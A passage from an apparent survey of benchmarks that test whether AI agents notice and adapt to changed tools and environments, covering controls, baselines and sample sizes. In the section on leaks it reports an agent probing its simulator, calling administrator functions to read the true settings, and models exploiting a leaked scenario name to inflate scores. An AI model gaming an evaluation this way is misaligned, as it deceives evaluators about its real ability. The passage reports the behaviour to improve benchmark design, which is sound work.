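The instructions are a much larger hint. They tell the agent that the rule "may or may not change during the episode", that a markedly worse batch means either its own rule is wrong or the rule has changed, and that it should consider more probes. This warning probably raises the agents' recognition scores, which makes GPT-6 Luna's 65.6% rate of identical reports more striking.

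The design also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. In episodes where the rule never changes, the agent reports only once, at the end. A second report at the usual point in the middle would show how often an agent's account changes for no reason, which is what one would want to know about Llama-3.1-8B.

### What probing again reveals

An agent's actions can provide evidence of whether it noticed the change that doesn't depend on what it says. In *AdaExploreBench*, repeating an old probe after the change directly tests whether the rule is different, because different payoffs for the same case prove that it is. The warehouse agent runs the same kind of test when it queries the first product again.

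Across the eight models, those that repeated more probes tended to score higher on change recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order). But models that probe more before the change have more old cases to repeat. When the designers divided the repeats by the number of distinct probes made before the change, the correlation fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that checking is useless, because a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with eight models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini 3.8 Flash but scored lower on change recognition, which suggests that models also differ in how they interpret the evidence.

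Within a single model, episodes with more repeated probes also tended to have better recognition (pooled correlation 0.37, or 0.28 after the same adjustment). Repeating a probe may reveal the change, or an agent that already suspects a change may repeat a probe to check.

Comparing runs with and without a rule change gives a cleaner signal that the paper doesn't use. GPT-6 Sol probed 92 distinct cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. The two settings were otherwise identical, so the 35 extra probes are a reaction to the change, whatever the model later reported. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash probed 12 more cases when the rule changed. GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-12B and the two smallest models probed one more or none, which fits their low recognition scores. An agent can react without probing more, for example by adjusting its choices according to the payoffs, so a difference of zero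 doesn't prove that it missed the change. But the measure doesn't require a judge or a question to the agent, and something similar can be calculated for any benchmark with a no-change control.

### Success without noticing

So far $b$ has been zero, but some agents succeed without noticing that the environment has changed. Repeating a call is enough when the failure is temporary, so an agent that retries every failed call three times will get through many of ToolMaze's temporary errors without forming any view of what went wrong. It only needs to notice that a call failed. Agents that call every group of tools on every turn, as some of Ye's did, don't even need to notice the failed call.

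The disclosure method would overestimate how often an agent notices changes if the agent always tries everything. Suppose it notices only one change in ten but succeeds 45% of the time whether or not it notices. Telling it about the change wouldn't raise its success rate, so its disclosure gain would be zero. Dividing its success rate without disclosure by its rate with disclosure would then give an $n$ of 1, as if it had noticed every change.

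In such cases, the identity implies that a small increase in $n$ raises the success rate by $r - b$ times that increase. If an agent does as well without noticing as with it, better detection won't improve its score.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* may contain an example. It compares recovery with the agreement between two runs with no fault, which was only 63.3% because agents vary from run to run. Of the faults it tested, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Wrong values didn't, although agents often failed to treat them as a problem. Many of the wrong values may not have affected the outcome, or the agents that noticed them may have done no better than those that didn't. Models with reasoning noticed less and replanned more often than their counterparts without it, but their recovery was no better.

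An agent can also recover with only a partial understanding of the problem. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, an extra invisible character in the first line of a script prevented it from starting. GPT-5.4-mini suspected a bad program path or the wrong kind of line ending, never inspected the character, and ran the script through `bash` instead, which worked. Such workarounds are less reliable than those based on a diagnosis. When GPT-5.5 got past an obstacle, it passed the task 96% of the time if it had diagnosed the obstacle and 68% if it hadn't. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64% and 20%. The diagnosis may not explain the difference, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easier to deal with.

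A designer can estimate a lower bound for $b$ by running a simple script that never interprets tool results, such as one that retries each failed call and then moves to the next tool. If the script passes 40% of the changed tasks, a language model's 45% pass rate is weak evidence that it noticed the changes.

### A design that would settle the matter

Sorting finished runs by whether the agent noticed the change can't show how much noticing helps, because the changes that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix. The designer has to control what the agent knows. Ye's method of continuing several copies of a saved session would make this possible. The success rates below are invented.

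| Copy | What happens at the change point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing changes | 90% |
| False alert | Nothing changes, but a message says that something may no longer work as before | 88% |
| Silent | The environment changes | 45% |
| Alert | The environment changes, and the same vague message arrives | 55% |
| Description | The environment changes, and a message says exactly what is different | 80% |

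In this example, the silent change lowers performance by 45 points. The vague alert restores 10 of them, which is the part of the loss due to not noticing. The description restores another 25, so the agent's main weakness is working out what changed. The last 10 points reflect the difficulty of finishing the task under the new conditions. Both messages arrive at the change point, so the agent can't use them to plan around the change from the beginning. The false alert measures the harm done by the message itself, which is 2 points here.

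To measure noticing directly, the designer can also copy the silent and control runs a few steps later, ask each copy whether anything has changed, then discard it. The question never appears in the original runs, so it can't act as a hint. The answers give a detection rate from the silent runs and a false-alarm rate from the control. The method requires the designer to save and restore the whole environment, which is practical for simulated tools but difficult for live websites.

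*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* is closest to this design because it scores noticing, acting and recovering separately and compares the results with fault-free runs. It also tested a prompt asking the agent to check after each call, but this didn't close the gap between faults that report an error and faults that silently return wrong values. Adding the vague alert and the full description would show whether the agents' remaining difficulty was in suspecting a fault or in identifying it.

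Singh and colleagues' benchmark could partly separate the two failures with one extra condition. Its changes are in place from the first step, so there is no earlier history to copy. But the benchmark could add a note saying only that something in the environment is non-standard. Comparing results under this note and the existing one, which says what is non-standard, would separate the benefit of warning the agent from the benefit of telling it what is different.

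## What else can lower the score, and the controls that rule it out

An agent can lose points on a changed task for reasons unrelated to noticing the change or recovering from it. The new environment may be harder to work in. The run may be so long that the agent loses track of what it learned earlier, or a random fault may send it off course. A clean run controls for only some of these. To attribute a loss to the change itself, a designer needs five conditions.

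### Five conditions and a worked split

The table applies them to the warehouse task, with invented success rates.

| Condition | What the stock tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment throughout | Counts single units from start to finish | 80% |
| New environment throughout | Counts boxes of twelve from the first call | 60% |
| Switch | Counts units, then boxes from the sixth call, with no notice | 45% |
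| Disclosed switch | Does the same, but the instructions state the change | 55% |
| No-change control | Continues a copy of the switch run after the fifth call, still counting units | should be about 80% |

The switch costs 35 points compared with the old environment. Three subtractions account for the loss:

$$80 - 45 = (80 - 60) + (55 - 45) + (60 - 55) = 20 + 10 + 5$$

An agent that never knew the old environment also loses the 20 points, so they come from the new environment itself. Telling an agent about the change restores 10 of the other 15. The last 5 come from having to switch, and the agent loses them even when it knows about the change. For example, it may slip back into reading the figures as single units.

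The no-change control can show that the sum is wrong, although it isn't included in the sum. If agents succeed in only 70% of control runs, 10 of the 35 points would have been lost without any change.

The no-change control becomes essential when a designer excludes runs in which the agent never learned the first version of the environment. The remaining runs are the better ones, so comparing them with the average of all no-change runs would be unfair. The designer has to apply the same filter to the control runs before comparing the two.

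### What the split assumes

The calculation assumes that losses add up in percentage points. On that scale, the harder environment accounts for more of the loss than the switch, but in proportional terms the two are equal. The new environment reduces successes from 80 to 60, and the switch reduces them from 60 to 45, so each removes a quarter.

An agent may also score lower after a switch because it has less time to learn the new environment. An agent that starts with boxes has eight products in which to work out the unit, while one that first meets them at the sixth call has three. Some of the 15 points may come from this shorter time and not from difficulty giving up the old rule. A designer can check this by giving the agent that starts in the new environment only as many steps as the other agent has left after the switch.

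The most doubtful assumption is that disclosure wouldn't help an agent that starts in the new environment. The 5-point drop attributed to switching comes from comparing an agent that knows about the boxes with one that has to discover them. If agents that start with boxes and know about them succeed 75% of the time, the drop is 20 points. Singh and colleagues found that disclosure helps a great deal when the environment is altered from the start, so a careful designer would add a sixth condition in which agents start with boxes and are told about them.

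Some tests avoid the problem by making the new environment no harder than the old one. The commands in Toh and colleagues' terminal have meaningless names before and after the reassignment, so the new assignment is no harder to learn than the original. The tool groups in Ye's test are interchangeable. *AdaExploreBench* comes close, because its new rule has the same form as the old one. Its designers keep a rule change only if each of the four actions is the best choice in 15% to 35% of cases both before and after the change, so an agent can't do well or badly by always choosing the same action. But they didn't test agents on the new rule from the start, so they haven't shown that it is equally hard.

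On ordinary websites, nobody can guarantee that tasks are equally hard on the original and altered sites, but Yin and colleagues' recordings of people offer a rough check. People's success fell by 10 points on the altered sites, which suggests that some of the agents' larger drop comes from harder tasks.

### Floors, ceilings and relative loss

A gap in percentage points can mislead when success rates are very low or very high. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in several ways and tested each version on the Endless Terminals pairs. The training methods included GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The last column divides the gap by the clean success rate.

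| Version of Qwen3-8B | Clean | Changed | Gap | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO on original and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same tasks, with rewards for new fixes after a diagnosed failure | 53.9% | 25.1% | 28.8 | 53% |

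Judged only by the gap between clean and changed scores, the last version adapts best and the model before training comes second, even though it passes only 7% of the changed tasks. The fourth version scores higher than the last on both clean and changed tasks, but its gap is larger because its higher clean score leaves more room for a drop.

Singh and colleagues conclude that training on original tasks improves both scores without narrowing the adaptation gap. This is true when the gap is measured in points. In relative terms, GRPO left the loss unchanged, but ECHO reduced it from 80% to 62%. Whether general training improves adaptation therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

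Relative loss can be unreliable when a model has few successes. A model that passes two clean tasks and one changed task has lost half of its successes, but a single lucky run could reverse the result. This is another reason to report both success rates, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

When a task is easy for an agent, the agent can get worse without failing more often, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it needed more actions to handle reassigned commands. Singh and colleagues encountered this ceiling effect while building their benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini passed many of the original Endless Terminals tasks on every attempt, so they couldn't use its results to rank those tasks by difficulty and had to add a weaker model, Ministral-14B.

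An agent that has learned nothing can still score well above zero. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs a drone by setting the strength of seven components. It can test designs on up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits one design for a final mission of 1,000 drones. Hidden causal rules determine how many survive. Submitting the starting design unchanged gets 49.0% of the drones through, and random settings get 52.0%. The best of 30 models averaged 68.0%, against a calculated optimum of 78% to 85%. If that model lost everything it had learned, its score would fall by only about 16 to 19 points. Calibrated accuracy in *AdaExploreBench* avoids this problem by scoring random choice as zero.

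### Long runs and lucky starts

Performance can decline during a run even if nothing changes, because the growing history makes earlier evidence harder to find or pushes it out of the model's working memory. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 1.3% by the final batch in *AdaExploreBench*, which suggests the long context as a possible cause. In Ye's control, where the working tools stayed the same, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 80% of turns, compared with 39% after a switch to a new group of tools. A perfect agent would complete 100%, so 20 points of the 61-point shortfall, about a third, are unrelated to the switch.

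Comparing an agent's performance before and after a change within the same run is especially risky. An agent in *CausalGame* tends to submit the design that did best in small trials, and part of that design's success is usually luck. Chen and colleagues looked at runs in which 75% to 85% of the drones survived the trials. In the final mission, survival fell by an average of 4.5 points for agents that hadn't worked out the causes and rose by 3.0 for those that had. They treat the fall as a sign of overfitting to small samples. A designer without a control who had also changed the environment between the trials and the mission would attribute the 4.5-point fall to that change.

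### When two baselines disagree

*AdaExploreBench* provides both kinds of comparison, and they conflict for GPT-6 Sol. In runs where the rule changed, the model's accuracy fell at the change and was still at least 6.9 points below its earlier level in the last two batches. Yet its average over the whole episode was only 0.6 points lower than in runs where the rule never changed (p = 0.889). It chose the best action in 65.7% of cases with the change and 65.6% without it.

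The paper explains that GPT-6 Sol's score with the rule change is already near its ceiling without the change, which describes the result more than it explains it. The appendix adds detailed figures but no further reason. The model can also score higher, since it reached 66.6% when the harness left finished cases in the history, even though the rule still changed (p = 0.004 for the improvement).

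The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches, so about half the cases come after the change. Before it, the two kinds of episode are the same test and should produce the same accuracy, so an overall difference of 0.6 points means a difference of about 1.2 points in the second half. In episodes with the change, accuracy throughout that half was probably at least 6.9 points below its earlier level, since the last two batches came after most of the recovery. If so, accuracy in episodes without a change must also have averaged more than 5 points below that level.

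GPT-6 Sol may get worse late in a run even when the rule stays the same, perhaps because of the length of the history. The two sets of runs may also have differed by chance before the change. The choice of cases could matter too, because the designers choose the later cases so that the rule change alters the best action in half of them. Without a rule change, results on these cases and on ordinary random cases differed by at most 2.1 points, but the designers left GPT-6 Sol out of this check.

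Extra probing could also explain the result. The model probed far more cases when the rule changed, and the new evidence might have corrected its mistakes about the factors that stayed the same. However, forcing it to probe before every batch raised its total number of probes from 99 to 120 and lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points. Extra probes could still help if the model chooses when to make them. Batch-by-batch accuracy in the runs without a change would show which explanation is right.

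Comparing against unchanged episodes better measures how much the change lowered the score, because it cancels out anything that would have happened anyway. The drop within a run is better evidence that the change affected the agent when it happened. Averaging over a whole episode understates the drop because it includes cases from before the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14.7 points overall, which means it lost roughly 29 points on the cases after the change.

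### Random faults, false alarms and warnings

Random faults can also lower the score if an agent mistakes them for lasting changes. Toh and colleagues tested timeouts and reassigned commands separately to show how much each lowers the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 45% of episodes with neither, 10% with timeouts alone and none with reassignment alone. Most of its failures would have occurred even without any change to the commands.

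Timeouts can't lower the score by using up actions, because a call that times out doesn't count towards the limit of 100 actions or the ten-action countdown. An agent that simply repeats the call loses nothing. A lower score must therefore come from how the agent responds, including any effect of the timeout messages on its context.

Combining only timeouts and reassigned commands would test whether an agent can tell noise from change when both occur. Telling them apart might still be easy here, because a timeout has its own message, while a reassigned command returns the wrong kind of output or rejects its parameters. A harder version would make the reassigned command's new behaviour look like a fault.

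An agent can also suspect a change when nothing has gone wrong. This lowers its score on clean tasks, which makes the adaptation gap smaller. Suppose a trusting agent passes 80% of clean tasks and 45% of changed ones, while a suspicious agent wastes so many steps on checking that it passes 62% of clean tasks and 45% of changed ones. The suspicious agent's gap is 17 points instead of 35, although it adapts no better. Singh and colleagues' last training method, which rewarded new fixes after a diagnosed failure, may have had a similar effect. The model investigated or revised its approach soon after 88% of failures, compared with 32% for a comparable model without those rewards. The share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and both success rates fell.

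Warning an agent that the rules may change can produce the same suspicion. *AdaExploreBench* includes such a warning in its instructions whether or not the rule changes. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't isolate the warning's effect because both conditions include it. Measuring that effect requires runs with and without the warning in both the changed and clean environments. If the warning raises success on changed tasks from 45% to 52% and lowers it on clean tasks from 80% to 76%, the gap shrinks by 11 points, but only 7 of those come from better adaptation.

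### The harness and the prompt

A harness shared by two conditions can still affect one more than the other. In *AdaExploreBench*, a model that sends a malformed answer gets one chance to correct it, after which the unanswered cases count as wrong. The benchmark limits each reply to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) for the four smaller models and 32,768 for the others. If a rule change makes a small model reason for longer, the model will reach its limit more often after the change, and the resulting drop in score will look like poor adaptation.

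The 32-turn limit in Singh and colleagues' runs could also penalise agents that need extra steps to recover. The turn counts are some evidence against this. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adapted well, used only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average when the environment changed. The three weakest models used less than one extra turn on average, so they more often stopped early than ran out of turns. Because these are averages, some runs may still have reached the limit.

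Small changes to the prompt can also affect the score. Singh and colleagues prompted the version of Qwen3-8B trained on original and altered tasks to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Without further training, its success rate rose from 59.8% to 61.3% on clean tasks and from 29.5% to 32.6% on changed ones. Without the clean-task scores, a reader would credit the whole 3.1-point gain on changed tasks to better adaptation.

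The same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. Chen and colleagues compared models that answered from a single prompt with the same models working over many turns with tools. The multi-turn setup raised drone survival by 9.4 points for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort and lowered it by 10.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They note that the two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature matters. Because the effect varies by model, a ranking of models by adaptation could also change from one harness to another.

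### When the environment gives the change away

A leak raises the score on the changed task instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues found one because some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. In one setup, the agent could run its own commands, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro often used them to examine the simulator instead of experimenting with drones. It asked for a list of every address the simulator would respond to, then called administrator functions that returned the true settings.

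One scenario changes the conditions between the trials and the final mission without telling the agent. The simulator's replies included the experiment's internal name, which ended in "env_shift". The agent's log shows that it concluded from this name that the environment shifts between the two stages and that the conditions it had optimised for might no longer apply. Its trials had given no evidence of a change. A grader looking only at the outcome would conclude that the agent adapts well.

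The leak affected 13 models in the main multi-turn setup. They repeated the hidden scenario name in their final reports, at rates from 20% of trials for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1. Survival in those trials was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed the name. That average covers every kind of scenario name, so it doesn't measure how much knowing about a shift helps. GLM-5.1 reached 94% survival with the name, above the calculated optimum of 78% to 85%, so a better drone design alone doesn't easily explain the gain.

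Chen and colleagues hid the name, blocked the administrator functions and reported their main results from the corrected version. Comparing scores before and after the correction is a useful control because it shows how much the leak distorted them. Searching transcripts for a benchmark's internal names takes little effort and could catch similar leaks elsewhere.

Probing the simulator also used up steps, and many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs ended without a final design. Chen and colleagues call these runs failures but exclude them from the average survival rate. Excluding failures can inflate a model's score, so a benchmark that does this should report how many runs it excluded for each condition.

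### Choosing tasks with one model

AGNI, Singh and colleagues' pipeline, may favour GPT-5.5, because that model must solve each version of a task at least once in eight attempts. If the model has probability $p$ of solving an altered task, the chance that the task passes this check is

$$1 - (1 - p)^8$$

which is 34% for a task it solves 5% of the time and over 99% for one it solves half the time. The filter therefore removes many of the tasks that GPT-5.5 finds nearly impossible. It doesn't remove those that are nearly impossible only for other models.

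The design also puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because AGNI breaks assumptions taken from that model's own solutions, though the other models encounter the alterations too. Singh and colleagues counted the failed runs that never touched the altered component, failures that are hard to blame directly on the change. These made up at most 10% of any model's failures in any collection, and usually less.

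This evidence shows that the changes affect models other than GPT-5.5. It doesn't resolve the problem of the missing tasks, because GPT-5.5 can still handle a change unusually well even if that change affects every model. Any advantage for GPT-5.5 doesn't seem overwhelming, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a smaller gap on two of the three collections and Kimi-2.6 had a smaller one on Endless Terminals. A better check would be to let several models do the filtering, then recalculate each model's score without the tasks that only that model had qualified.

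The size of the average gap also depends on which pairs the designers chose. Singh and colleagues picked the final pairs to cover easy, medium and hard tasks, and small, medium and large effects of the change. A different mix would have changed the 30.7-point average on Endless Terminals. Comparisons between models on the same pairs are more informative than the average itself.

### How many runs are enough

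The smaller the part of the loss a designer wants to measure, the more runs it takes. Suppose two conditions have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For the invented warehouse results:

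| Comparison | Difference | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment and switch | 35 points | 26 |
| Old environment and new environment | 20 points | 78 |
| Switch and disclosed switch | 10 points | 388 |
| New environment and disclosed switch | 5 points | 1,529 |

Two dozen runs are enough to show that scores drop when the environment changes, but measuring how much of the drop comes from the switch itself takes over 1,500 runs in each condition. Many published tests are large enough to detect the overall drop but too small to separate its causes.

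Pairing, or running both conditions on the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the agent passes 50 in both conditions, 10 only in the new environment, 5 only after the disclosed switch, and 35 in neither. The success rates are again 60% and 55%, but only the 15 tasks with different results carry information about the difference. With this much agreement between the conditions, about 460 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

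*AdaExploreBench* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each of 256 episodes, it takes the difference between a model's scores in two conditions, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. The test detected a gain of only 2.2 points for Gemma-4-12B when the rule stayed the same (p = 0.003). The paper also applies it to the seven models' average gains, with p = 0.016. That is the smallest p-value the test can produce with seven models, and it occurs whenever all seven gains are positive. One of the gains was only 0.1 points, so this p-value is evidence of a consistent direction, not a large effect.

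Pairing also let Ye detect DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss of set-shifting accuracy with only 16 starting histories. For unpaired groups, Ye accepts a difference only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap. This strict rule can miss real differences, so overlapping intervals aren't evidence that two models behave alike.

Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 100% to 90% under reassignment is only two failures. Two failures placed at random among the 40 episodes would land in the same condition nearly half the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reassignment hurt this model, although the average over 15 models is more reliable.

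Repeating each task helps separate a real effect from chance, but repeated runs aren't as informative as new tasks. Singh and colleagues' five runs on each of the 87 Terminal-Bench 2 pairs give 435 runs per model and version. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, these are worth only

$$\frac{435}{1 + (5-1) \times 0.5} = 145$$

independent runs. A designer who treats all 435 as independent will report intervals that are too narrow. The simplest remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, together with all their repeats.

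The table shows which of these controls the main experiments in seven tests contain.

| Test | Runs in the old environment | Check on the new environment's difficulty | Change disclosed | No-change copy of the same session | False alarms measured | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | yes | every changed run starts in it, so difficulty and adaptation mix | yes | no, since nothing switches mid-run | no | 345 pairs, 5 runs each |
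| Yin and colleagues | yes | people tried 140 tasks | no | no | no | 519 pairs, mostly 1 run each |
| Ye | yes, as the control | tool groups are interchangeable | no, only general advice in an extra condition | yes | partly, as unnecessary calls in the control | 16 histories |
| Toh and colleagues | yes | codes are meaningless before and after | no | no | no | 20 episodes per condition |
| *AdaExploreBench* | yes | new rule has the same form, but no runs start with it | no, only a warning in every run | no, separate runs of the same episodes | no | 256 paired episodes |
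| Hui and colleagues | for four models, with a different checklist | no | no | no | no | 227 tasks, 3 runs each |
| Zhu and colleagues | yes | no | no, only a general warning | no | no | 400 tasks, 5 versions each |

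## What a score says about other changes and real use

Even a test with all of these controls measures only how an agent handles one kind of change, made at one point in the task, in one harness. People who use the results usually want to know more, such as whether an agent that copes with a blocked command will also cope with an updated tool or a cancelled flight.

### Does it matter when the change happens?

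In the warehouse example, the stock tool could start counting boxes instead of single units at the sixth call, before the first call, or overnight between two runs. At the sixth call, the agent already has five readings in single units, and before the first call it has none. After an overnight change, what the agent starts with depends on what the harness keeps from the previous day. If the harness keeps nothing, the agent starts as if it had never used the tool. If it keeps notes, the agent may read "the stock tool counts single units" and start work with a false belief.

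Earlier readings give the agent something to check the tool against, but also a reason to trust the old rule. A change during the run could therefore be easier or harder to handle than the same change made beforehand.

Only a switch during the run can show how an agent is affected by habits and beliefs it formed earlier in the same episode. In Ye's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs that had settled on one group of tools kept going back to it after it stopped working. An agent that keeps retrying `nohup` in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks looks much the same in a transcript, but its habit comes from training. The remedies may differ, since removing old tool results from the agent's history might weaken a habit formed during the run but would do nothing about one from training.

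Singh and colleagues always make the change before the run and Ye always makes it during the run, so neither can measure how much the timing matters. A direct comparison would need a longer task, such as launching three servers. In one condition `nohup` would fail from the start, and in the other it would work twice and then fail. The agent would need the same number of turns after its first failed launch in both conditions, since otherwise it would have less time to recover when the failure came later.

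### New versions between runs

Software often changes between runs. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the release histories of 515 published servers. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%.

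Old releases often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulate new ones. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 picks one of 11 kinds of modification, such as adding a tool, adding a parameter or rewriting a description, and edits a server's source code while keeping its existing functions working. Another model then tests the edited server. The benchmark has 123 servers and 201 tasks. Each task runs once with the original servers, once after three rounds and once after five. A judge model scores how fully the agent completed the task, from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the twelve models.

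| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2% |

Liu and colleagues read the losses as a failure to adapt, but the agent never meets the earlier version. It starts each run with descriptions of the current tools, and those tools stay the same until the end. In the warehouse table of five conditions, this corresponds to comparing the old environment throughout with the new environment throughout. A lower score shows that the modified tools are harder to use for these tasks. (The models may also know the original servers from training, since the code is public, but the benchmark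 can't separate that from difficulty.)

Their case study fits this reading. A user wanted the morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, the agent gave the ticket tool the two city names, got every train and earned full marks. The modified description included a note that another tool can look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between one station in each city, and scored 5. It had followed the new documentation, but the old routine would have worked better.

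Liu and colleagues also tested 86 tasks on real past versions of 50 servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem exists in real software too. But the older versions gave lower scores here, whereas the newer ones did in the simulation. Both results likely arose because the designers wrote and filtered the tasks using one version, so the tasks suit any other version less well.

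### Memory of an earlier version

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing outdated knowledge. Its system, ProEvolve, represents the data and tools of a simulated online shop as a graph, in which tools link one piece of information to another. The original shop has 51 tools. A language model edits the graph in three stages, and a coding agent turns each new graph into working software. The first stage adds a feature, such as a wish list. The second adds shortcuts, such as one tool that does the work of several. The third removes something, such as the address book. Repeating this 50 times gave 200 versions of the shop, with 15 tasks each.

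The published comparison of models covers only one sequence of four versions. The score is the share of the simulated customer's requests that the agent satisfies. The table shows the scores in per cent for agents that keep nothing between tasks.

| Model | Original shop | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Something removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 36.9 |
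| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.8 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 45.3 |

Each version has its own tasks, so a lower score in a later column may only mean that its tasks are harder. Differences between models are more informative. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek grew from 3.5 points to 28 and then vanished, which a general rise in difficulty wouldn't explain. Chance might explain some of this change, since each score comes from only 15 tasks with four runs each.

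In another condition, the agent could also read its five most recent conversations, which after an update might include some from the previous version. In the original shop, this memory raised the average score of the five models by about 2 points. After the removal, it lowered the average by 5 points, and four of the five models did worse with it. Outdated experience would produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin because only the first five of the 15 tasks after an update could draw on conversations from the earlier version. Giving the agents summaries of past conversations instead had no consistent effect. Li and colleagues conclude that simply supplying past experience isn't enough.

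### Does skill on one kind of change predict skill on another?

The two benchmarks of evolving tools had opposite results on which changes are hard. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on the ten-point scale, while removing one lowered it by only 0.13. In ProEvolve's shop, the five models' average rose from 52% to 57% after the new feature and fell from 58% to 42% after the removal.

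Differences in design probably explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues keep the task the same, so a new tool is mostly a distraction, and they suggest that removals tend to clear away redundant tools. ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so its tasks can use a new feature and may have to work around a missing service. The claim that agents cope well when tools disappear is roughly true of Liu and colleagues' benchmark but false of ProEvolve. A label such as "removal" is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere unless the reader also knows whether the task needed what was removed.

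In Toh and colleagues' terminal, Claude Sonnet 5 handled reassigned commands perfectly but not countdowns. Model rankings can also depend on the kind of change. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within a point of each other on *STT-Arena*, but on the evolving servers GPT-5.4 lost nearly three times as large a share of its score as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

There is better evidence that skill carries over between sets of tasks when the changes come from the same source. Singh and colleagues' seven models rank in a similar order on Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2 when ordered by the share of clean successes they lost, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation is only 0.57 when they are ordered by the adaptation gap in points, partly because weak models have few clean successes to lose on the harder collection. Seven models is a small sample, and GPT-5.5 devised the changes for both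 collections, so the agreement shows consistency across tasks but not across unrelated kinds of change.

### Training on altered environments

If adapting is a general skill, training on some changes should help with others. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks. They trained one copy of the model on all the tasks in their original form. For a second copy, they kept half of the tasks unchanged and replaced the rest with altered versions made by AGNI, their pipeline for breaking assumptions. They trained both copies with GRPO, then tested them on tasks neither had seen.

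| Test | Trained on originals only | Half the training tasks altered |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals, clean | 56.9% | 56.2% |
| Endless Terminals, changed | 11.1% | 27.6% |
| TB-Lite, changed | 2.7% | 4.1% |

Success on changed Endless Terminals tasks more than doubled while clean performance barely moved, so the better score doesn't come from greater general competence at these tasks. The gain on TB-Lite, a collection the training didn't use, was much smaller, from three tasks out of 118 to about five. Training on both the original and altered versions of the same tasks also helped Qwen3-14B, a larger model. Its success on changed tasks rose from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. The direction is consistent, but the success rates are too low to show precisely how much of the skill transferred.

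TB-Lite is also a limited test of transfer, because AGNI made the changes in its tasks too. The tasks are new to the model, but it could have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like, such as a script placed in front of a familiar command or an unexpected configuration setting. Training on three of Singh and colleagues' four categories of change and testing on the fourth would be stricter, and testing on Toh and colleagues' reassigned commands would be stricter still.

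One result suggests that part of the skill is general. Training with ECHO on only unaltered tasks raised success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks to 26.3%, close to the 27.6% reached by training on altered tasks. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model notice when something is wrong. But ECHO also raised success on unaltered tasks, so some of its gain must come from being better at terminal work overall.

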